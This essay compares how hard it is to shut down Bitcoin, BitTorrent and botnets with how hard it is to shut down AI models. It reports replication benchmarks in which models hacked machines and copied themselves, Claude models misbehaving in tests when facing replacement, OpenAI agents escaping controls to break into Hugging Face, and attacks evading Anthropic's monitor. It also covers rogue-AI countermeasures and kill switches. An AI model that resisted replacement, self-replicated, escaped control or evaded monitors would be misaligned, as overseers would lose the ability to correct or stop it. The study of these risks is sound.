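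The developers realised that they should ask miners to downgrade rather than ask everyone to upgrade, because the new version could accept both chains while the older one could accept only its own. If most miners went back to the old version, its chain would overtake the other, and every node would follow it. Two large mining pools, BTC Guild and Slush, downgraded. The split lasted about six hours, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013). Miners lost the rewards for 24 blocks, or 600 bitcoins.

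Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* argues that central coordination saved Bitcoin. The developers agreed on a plan within about 40 minutes of understanding the problem, and BTC Guild had enough power to decide the outcome alone. Thousands of small miners might each have waited for the others to move first. Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thought Bitcoin would have carried on even if the developers had done nothing. Princeton CITP replies that the split could then have lasted days, giving thieves time to spend the same coins once on each chain. One user did this with a $10,000 payment to show that it was possible.

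The developers also held a key that let them send a warning to every node. They have since removed this alert system, partly because anyone who obtained the key could have misused it.

### A chain that its miners abandoned

Another split, in August 2026, was deliberate. Supporters of the BIP-110 proposal wanted to limit non-payment data in the blockchain. From 8 August, their nodes rejected any block that didn't signal support. CVJ.CH's *Bitcoin-Spaltung durch BIP-110 friert nach zwei Blöcken ein* (2026) reports that only 2.5 per cent of blocks had signalled support in the previous two weeks. The new chain stalled after two blocks, and its main group of miners stopped work the next day.

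The computing power shown for the pool behind the chain had fallen to about 1.25 exahashes a second. If the whole network still had about 953 exahashes a second, miners with only 1.25 would have needed five days on average to find a block and 29 years to reach the next difficulty adjustment. The chain's supporters had working nodes and the full payment history, but too few miners wanted to extend it. By the end of August, the supporters had relaunched the chain with a different mining puzzle, according to CryptoPotato's *Ripple CTO Emeritus*.

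### How concentrated Bitcoin is

Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) found that the two largest pools had about 43 per cent of all mining power in November 2025, and the four largest over 65 per cent. According to *Így bukik meg a Bitcoin legfontosabb ígérete a számok tükrében* (2026), in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, the six largest produced about 90 per cent of blocks in December 2025, up from less than 65 per cent in May 2017.

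A few pool operators could therefore block payments or rewrite recent ones if they worked together, or if someone forced them to. They could not create extra coins, because nodes would reject any block that contained them. Most of the machines belong to the pools' members, who could move to another pool once they noticed.

The software is even more concentrated. The Weal's *Bitcoin Network Power Struggle Over Anti-Spam Proposal* (2026) reports 23,153 public nodes in March 2026, with 79 per cent running Bitcoin Core and 21 per cent Bitcoin Knots. Knots is a modified version of Core, so a fault in their shared code could affect nearly every node. Operators choose when to install new versions, which makes a sudden failure like CrowdStrike's less likely. More variety would also be risky, because nodes must agree on which blocks are valid, and in 2013 a difference between versions split the network.

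### Cut cables and hidden nodes

Most countries exchange data through cables on the sea floor. *Bitcoin Under Stress* (Wu and Neumueller, 2026) simulated the loss of these cables and measured how many would have to fail before more than 10 per cent of Bitcoin's visible nodes lost contact with the rest. It also simulated attacks on the internet providers and hosting companies that connect the most nodes.

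| What fails | Share that must fail |
|---|---|
| Cables at random | 72–92%, depending on the year |
| Cables serving the best-connected countries | 45% |
| Cables that carry the most routes between countries | 20% |
| Network capacity, starting with the companies hosting the most nodes | 5% |

Reaching these thresholds would not destroy Bitcoin. Even when 98 per cent of cables were removed at random, only about 46 per cent of nodes lost contact, partly because the model left connections over land intact. Like Baran's grid, the network withstands heavy random damage, but it is much weaker against an attacker who knows which parts matter.

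Real cable failures have had little effect on Bitcoin. Of the 68 that Wu and Neumueller verified, 87 per cent changed the number of nodes by less than 5 per cent. In March 2024, damage to seven or eight cables off Côte d'Ivoire disrupted connections in 13 African countries, but the region had only five to seven Bitcoin nodes.

The table leaves out nodes that use Tor, a system that hides a computer's location by passing its traffic through volunteers' machines. The share of reachable nodes using Tor rose from almost nothing in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2025. When Wu and Neumueller included the volunteers' machines in the model, the threshold for random cable failures in 2025 rose from 78 to 86 per cent. Most of Tor's capacity is in Germany, France and the Netherlands, which have many cables and land connections. However, legal action in those countries, or a flaw in Tor's software, could disrupt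 many of the hidden nodes at once.

### Files that last while someone wants them

BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, splits each file into pieces. Users download pieces from one another, so a file can survive even if nobody has all of it. If a file has 1,000 pieces and each user has a random half, ten users have a 38 per cent chance of holding every piece between them, and twenty have a 99.9 per cent chance. In practice the odds are better, because the software is designed to download the rarest pieces first.

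Police and courts have found it easier to attack the services that help people find files. Napster, an earlier service, ran every search through its own servers and shut down in 2001 after losing in court. Swedish police seized servers belonging to The Pirate Bay, a site that lists BitTorrent files, in 2006 and 2014. The site came back within days the first time and after about seven weeks the second. The raids couldn't reach the files, which were on users' computers.

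A file can still disappear without any attack. BitTorrent rewards people for sharing while they download, but gives them no reason to stay connected afterwards. A popular film gains copies faster than it loses them, but an obscure recording may vanish when its last owner deletes it, even if millions of people still use the system. Bitcoin preserves old payment records better, because anyone who wants the complete chain has to store everybody's transactions.

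### The botnet that came back

Emotet began in 2014 as a program that attacked bank customers and grew into a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. It ran on several hundred servers around the world. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of the servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). According to NetSec.news, the operation led to two arrests, and in April police removed the program from infected machines.

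The police shut down the Emotet botnet completely, but some of the people who knew how to run it were still free, and it returned in November 2021. The gang behind another botnet, TrickBot, helped to rebuild it, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). The new network was small at first.

The gang also had a financial reason to rebuild Emotet. Investigators found that $10.5 million moved to a single cryptocurrency platform over two years, while the gang spent $500,000 maintaining its servers, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*. Even if much of the larger sum was not profit, rebuilding probably cost little compared with what the gang could earn.

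Police have faced the same problem with StealC, a program that steals passwords. After they acted against it in June 2026, its operators moved some of their work to a different hosting company. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that police took down another 102 servers in November. Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* notes that no arrests were announced.

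A botnet with no central server can also be stopped. Sality's infected machines, as many as a million at its peak, communicated directly with each other. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that authorities in four countries, working with two private organisations, cut the machines off from their operator on 31 August 2026. Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017.

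### Could anyone switch off Bitcoin?

China's ban is good evidence that no single government can easily switch off Bitcoin. No alliance of major powers has tried, so it is unknown whether several governments could do it together. People sometimes argue that another decentralised system would be unstoppable because nobody can switch off Bitcoin, but that assumes more than this evidence shows.

The United States, Russia and China together have about two-thirds of Bitcoin's mining power. If all three shut down every machine and the other miners continued, blocks would take about half an hour each for six weeks, and the network would then return to its normal pace. Seizing the machines would do more damage, because the three governments could then build the longest chain themselves and leave every payment out of it. Other nodes would accept the empty blocks because they break no rules.

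Users could change the puzzle to make the seized machines useless, as the BIP-110 supporters did with their own chain. But they would have to agree on the change and persuade exchanges and merchants to accept it. Users might also disagree about whether the new chain was still Bitcoin.

Bitcoin's best protection against such an alliance is that governments want different things. While China was expelling miners, some American states were passing laws to attract them. If stopping a network required ten governments, and each independently had an even chance of joining, all ten would join about once in 1,000 attempts. But governments influence each other, and a single alarming event could persuade many to act together.

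Bitcoin's record is too short to show that this risk is small. The network has run for nearly 18 years without a permanent failure, but at 95 per cent confidence that rules out only a constant risk above about 17 per cent a year. Even a successful attack would probably leave thousands of copies of the blockchain on disks around the world. Anyone could still read the old payments, but people could make new ones only if enough of them thought the network was worth restarting.

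## How close AI systems come

Copies of Bitcoin's payment records could outlast the network that uses them, and an AI model's weights could outlast every machine that runs the model. This is the basis of Geoffrey Hinton's claim that digital minds are immortal. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton told a conference in 2023 that digital intelligences don't die when their hardware does, and that anyone who finds another machine that can run the same instructions can bring them back. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," he said.

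In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton contrasts digital computers with brains and with analogue computers that exploit the quirks of their own hardware. What a brain or such an analogue computer has learned dies with it. A younger one can learn to imitate its outputs, but this is slow. Digital computers avoid the problem because many machines can run exactly the same model, but they need a lot of energy and precisely made parts. A digital model is therefore immortal only if somebody keeps the file and somebody keeps supplying power and working machines. Hinton accepted the second condition in 2023, when he suggested that AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations.

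### A file and a running agent

An AI model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a single disk. By the earlier arithmetic, copies on seven disks would preserve the file for more than a billion years on average if the disks failed independently and the owner replaced failed ones every year.

Running the model takes much more. To run at full speed, it has to fit in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Seven accelerators with 141 gigabytes each hold 987 gigabytes, slightly too little, while eight hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the model's working data. A server with eight such chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight American homes. An owner can use fewer chips by storing the parameters less precisely, which reduces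 accuracy, or by keeping some of them in slower memory, which reduces speed.

A model spread over eight accelerators stops if any one of them fails. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a year, there is only a 43 per cent chance that all eight last the year, and the first failure comes after about 14 months on average. Large installations need constant attention. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on as many as 16,384 accelerators, or about one every three hours.

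An agent also relies on information outside the weights, such as its instructions, its notes on unfinished work and the passwords to its accounts. A backup of only the weights preserves the model's abilities, but not what the agent was doing. Philosophers would disagree about whether the restored agent was the same one.

### Openly released weights

Some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, let anyone download the weights of their models. Once people in many countries have copies, the developer can't recall them, and NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* notes that the developer may have no direct control over models running on other people's hardware. Nobody has a list of all the copies, so a government that tried to destroy them couldn't be sure it had destroyed them all.

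The models in these files are increasingly close to the best available. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. The estimate depends on which tests are used to compare them.

A model's download count exaggerates how safe the file is, because people delete models they no longer use. Suppose 10,000 people have a copy and half of the remaining owners delete theirs each year. After 14 years, the expected number of copies is less than one. A few archives that checked and replaced their copies would protect an old model better than thousands of casual owners.

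A file of weights can't adapt to an opponent. People can retrain it, but the result is a new model derived from the old one. Openly released weights come close to practical immortality as information, at least while people keep copying them, but storing the file doesn't keep a model running.

### Models that one company runs

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret and run many copies in many data centres. A fire or a regional power cut can destroy some copies without stopping the service. However, each company controls all the copies of its own models and can decide to shut them down.

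In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate American users from everyone else, so it disabled access for all of them, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. The number of data centres and the distances between them made no difference. But the order applied to access, not to the weights themselves, and a company that still has the weights can start the model again.

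In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers later models that Anthropic uses heavily inside the company. One of its reasons was that Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic did not promise to keep retired models running.

Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights makes the models' survival depend on the company's. If Anthropic had a 3 per cent chance of closing in any year, the promise would have an even chance of lasting 23 years. A buyer might not keep the weights. More copies, held by more organizations, would protect the weights better against loss, but each copy would also be another target for thieves.

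### What an agent would need to maintain itself

Hinton's claim would mean more for an agent that could find new hardware without anyone's help. Such an agent would have to get computers, keep them running, pay for them or take them, and replace copies faster than it lost them. No known AI system does all this. The table compares the hypothetical agent with the two kinds of model that exist:

| Case | Semi-autonomous parts | Distance | Backup | Adaptation | What could end it |
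|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly released weights | Each complete file | Worldwide | An unknown number of private copies | Only if people retrain the model | Owners delete it, or nothing can run it |
| Closed model | Many running copies under one company | Many data centres | The company's archive | The company updates or replaces it | The company deletes it or loses it |
| Self-maintaining agent | Copies that can each act alone | Wherever it can get computers | Inactive copies of its weights and notes | Possible, but untested against determined opponents | Loss of power, chips or money, or destruction that outpaces copying |

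The agent could do better than the others on every property and still depend on an industry it doesn't control. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. An agent with 8,000 accelerators, no new supply and a 10 per cent yearly failure rate would have fewer than the eight it needs after about 66 years. The chips would probably fail faster as they aged, and the agent would need working cooling systems and power stations throughout.

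An AI agent might not need robots to keep itself running. People already run power stations and sell computing time, so an agent with money could buy electricity and computing from them. That would make it much easier to sustain than a mind that had to replace all of human industry, but it would also make the agent vulnerable to anyone who could freeze its accounts or persuade its suppliers to stop serving it. People have kept Bitcoin running because they profit from it, and they might likewise keep an agent running if they found it useful.

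### Tests of replication

An agent can replace lost copies only if it can set up new ones. Several research groups have tested parts of this ability.

RepliBench, a set of 20 tests by UK AISI, covers skills that replication would require. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by summer 2025. UK AISI ran the tests in a closed environment, used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible, and tested the skills separately. If replication took four steps, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only 13 per cent of the time. The models were weakest at the later steps, including keeping access to a computer once they had it. UK AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and found no evidence that models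 attempt replication spontaneously.

*SOCK* (2025), a separate set of tests, gave eight models several tasks in a controlled command-line environment. The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task, or 65 per cent.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence at once for Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They instructed each model to break into a particular computer and set up a working AI model there. The first rate below leaves out runs in which the model refused, and the second counts them as failures:

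| Model | Successes, excluding refusals | Rate | Rate with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The researchers had given each target computer a deliberate weakness and no other defences, and the Qwen models needed only one or two accelerators to run.

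Air and colleagues also tested whether a new copy could make another. For the larger Qwen model in the table, the second copy succeeded 9 per cent of the time and the third 6 per cent. Multiplying these rates by the 19 per cent for the first gives about one complete chain in 1,000 attempts. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model completed three steps in 2 hours 41 minutes, using machines the researchers had prepared in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

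Palisade's public simulator extrapolates from the measured rates to 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. That figure depends on an unlimited supply of equally vulnerable machines, and the researchers call it an upper limit. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable.

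Smaller models would be less conspicuous. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested models for Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication process in simplified tests, which left out some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect models of this size to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. They warn that a self-replicating population would have no central point to shut off, though it might take days to double.

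In the birth-death model, a population's survival depends on how often an agent copies itself and how fast defenders destroy the copies. If the number of copies would double every three days without opposition, for example, each copy must last more than 4.3 days on average, or the population will die out. These results give some idea of how often an agent could copy itself, but the tests did not measure how long a copy would last once people were looking for it.

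Long-term upkeep is the largest gap. The tests ended soon after the new copy started working, and the longest chain took less than three hours. To last for years, an agent would have to replace broken machines, keep paying its bills, and find new weaknesses as owners fixed the old ones, all while investigators studied its methods. Emotet needed people to rebuild it after police seized its servers. An AI agent might rebuild itself, which would leave police with nobody to arrest, but researchers have not shown that one can.

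### Three ways to fight a rogue AI

RAND has studied how to destroy an AI that has already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looks for measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone against an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity or the US government. He assumes that the AI might be able to survive without human maintainers, so his findings are not evidence that a real system could.

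The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, a pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components. But a metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and nobody can predict the damage under real conditions. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

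For this to work, the pulses would have to disable the right machines, and the United States would need enough suitable weapons. The attack would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back. If the AI had shielded machines or could restore itself from backups, people might lose power and communications without stopping it. Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from retaliating against what would look like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold, especially for a global attack.

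The second option is to shut down the internet, and he considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks tell each other where to send data. Stopping this would require control of nearly all the largest backbone providers, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- **Names.** Computers look up names such as website addresses in a system that relies on 13 root servers. Nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the United States, so this target is easier to reach. But stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead.
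- **Physical connections.** The world has more than 1,000 internet exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private links and connections within countries would still carry some.

A shutdown would also interrupt financial and public safety systems, and the communications people would need to organise a response. Even a complete shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to find and remove every copy.

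The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist proposed "digital vermin", which would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. But the restrictions that kept the hunter/killer under human control might also make it too weak to win, and without them it could go rogue itself. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

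He concludes that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore essential. RAND has also rehearsed such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

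### Cutting off known machines

Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres or isolating parts of a network, though he expects them to be important. He therefore hasn't shown that a rogue AI would be unstoppable. Local measures could eliminate one gradually by destroying copies faster than they reproduce. If each copy reproduces every 20 days on average but lasts only 10, a million copies will shrink to about one in nine months. That could be too slow to prevent a catastrophe, but it would eliminate an agent that global measures had failed to destroy.

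Large models are easier to cut off because few places have the chips and power to run them, but cutting their power may take longer than people expect. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. It finds that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the system's power fast enough. If companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. Officials might also struggle to locate the agent. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The legal obstacles could delay a shutdown for longer than backup generators, which run only until their fuel is gone.

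Companies can act faster on their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls during a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor now alerts OpenAI staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Each step in Palisade's longest chain took about 54 minutes, so a 30-minute limit could stop a similar agent before it finished its first copy, if the alarm sounded at the start.

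Detection is a weak point. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Twenty of the attacks evaded the monitor in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. The research organisation METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells a shutdown tool that blocks an agent's credentials. The tool can stop an agent without switching off any machine, but only if the agent needs those credentials to do its work.

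In *AI Kill Switches*, Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026) compare kill switches to the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. But unlike a refinery, which is in one place, an AI model may be on phones, laptops and servers that belong to many owners. People would have to find all of it before they could shut it down, as Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point notes in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

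American politicians proposed several shutdown laws in 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill had stalled by September, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), while California's governor asked a panel of experts to study the idea. Requiring developers to have these controls would work best for closed models, which their owners can already switch off, and would do much less about open-weight models on other people's computers.

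A shutdown mechanism in the chips could reach those computers too. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. If every advanced chip needed one, whoever issued the licences could disable copies of a model without knowing where they were. The proposal would deliberately create a common-mode failure, so a mistake in the licensing system or an attack on it could also disable hospitals, banks and the AI tools that defenders were using. Countries with access to such chips would need to agree on the rule, and the mechanism would have to resist tampering. Older chips without it would keep working until they wore out, and small models could run on ordinary processors.
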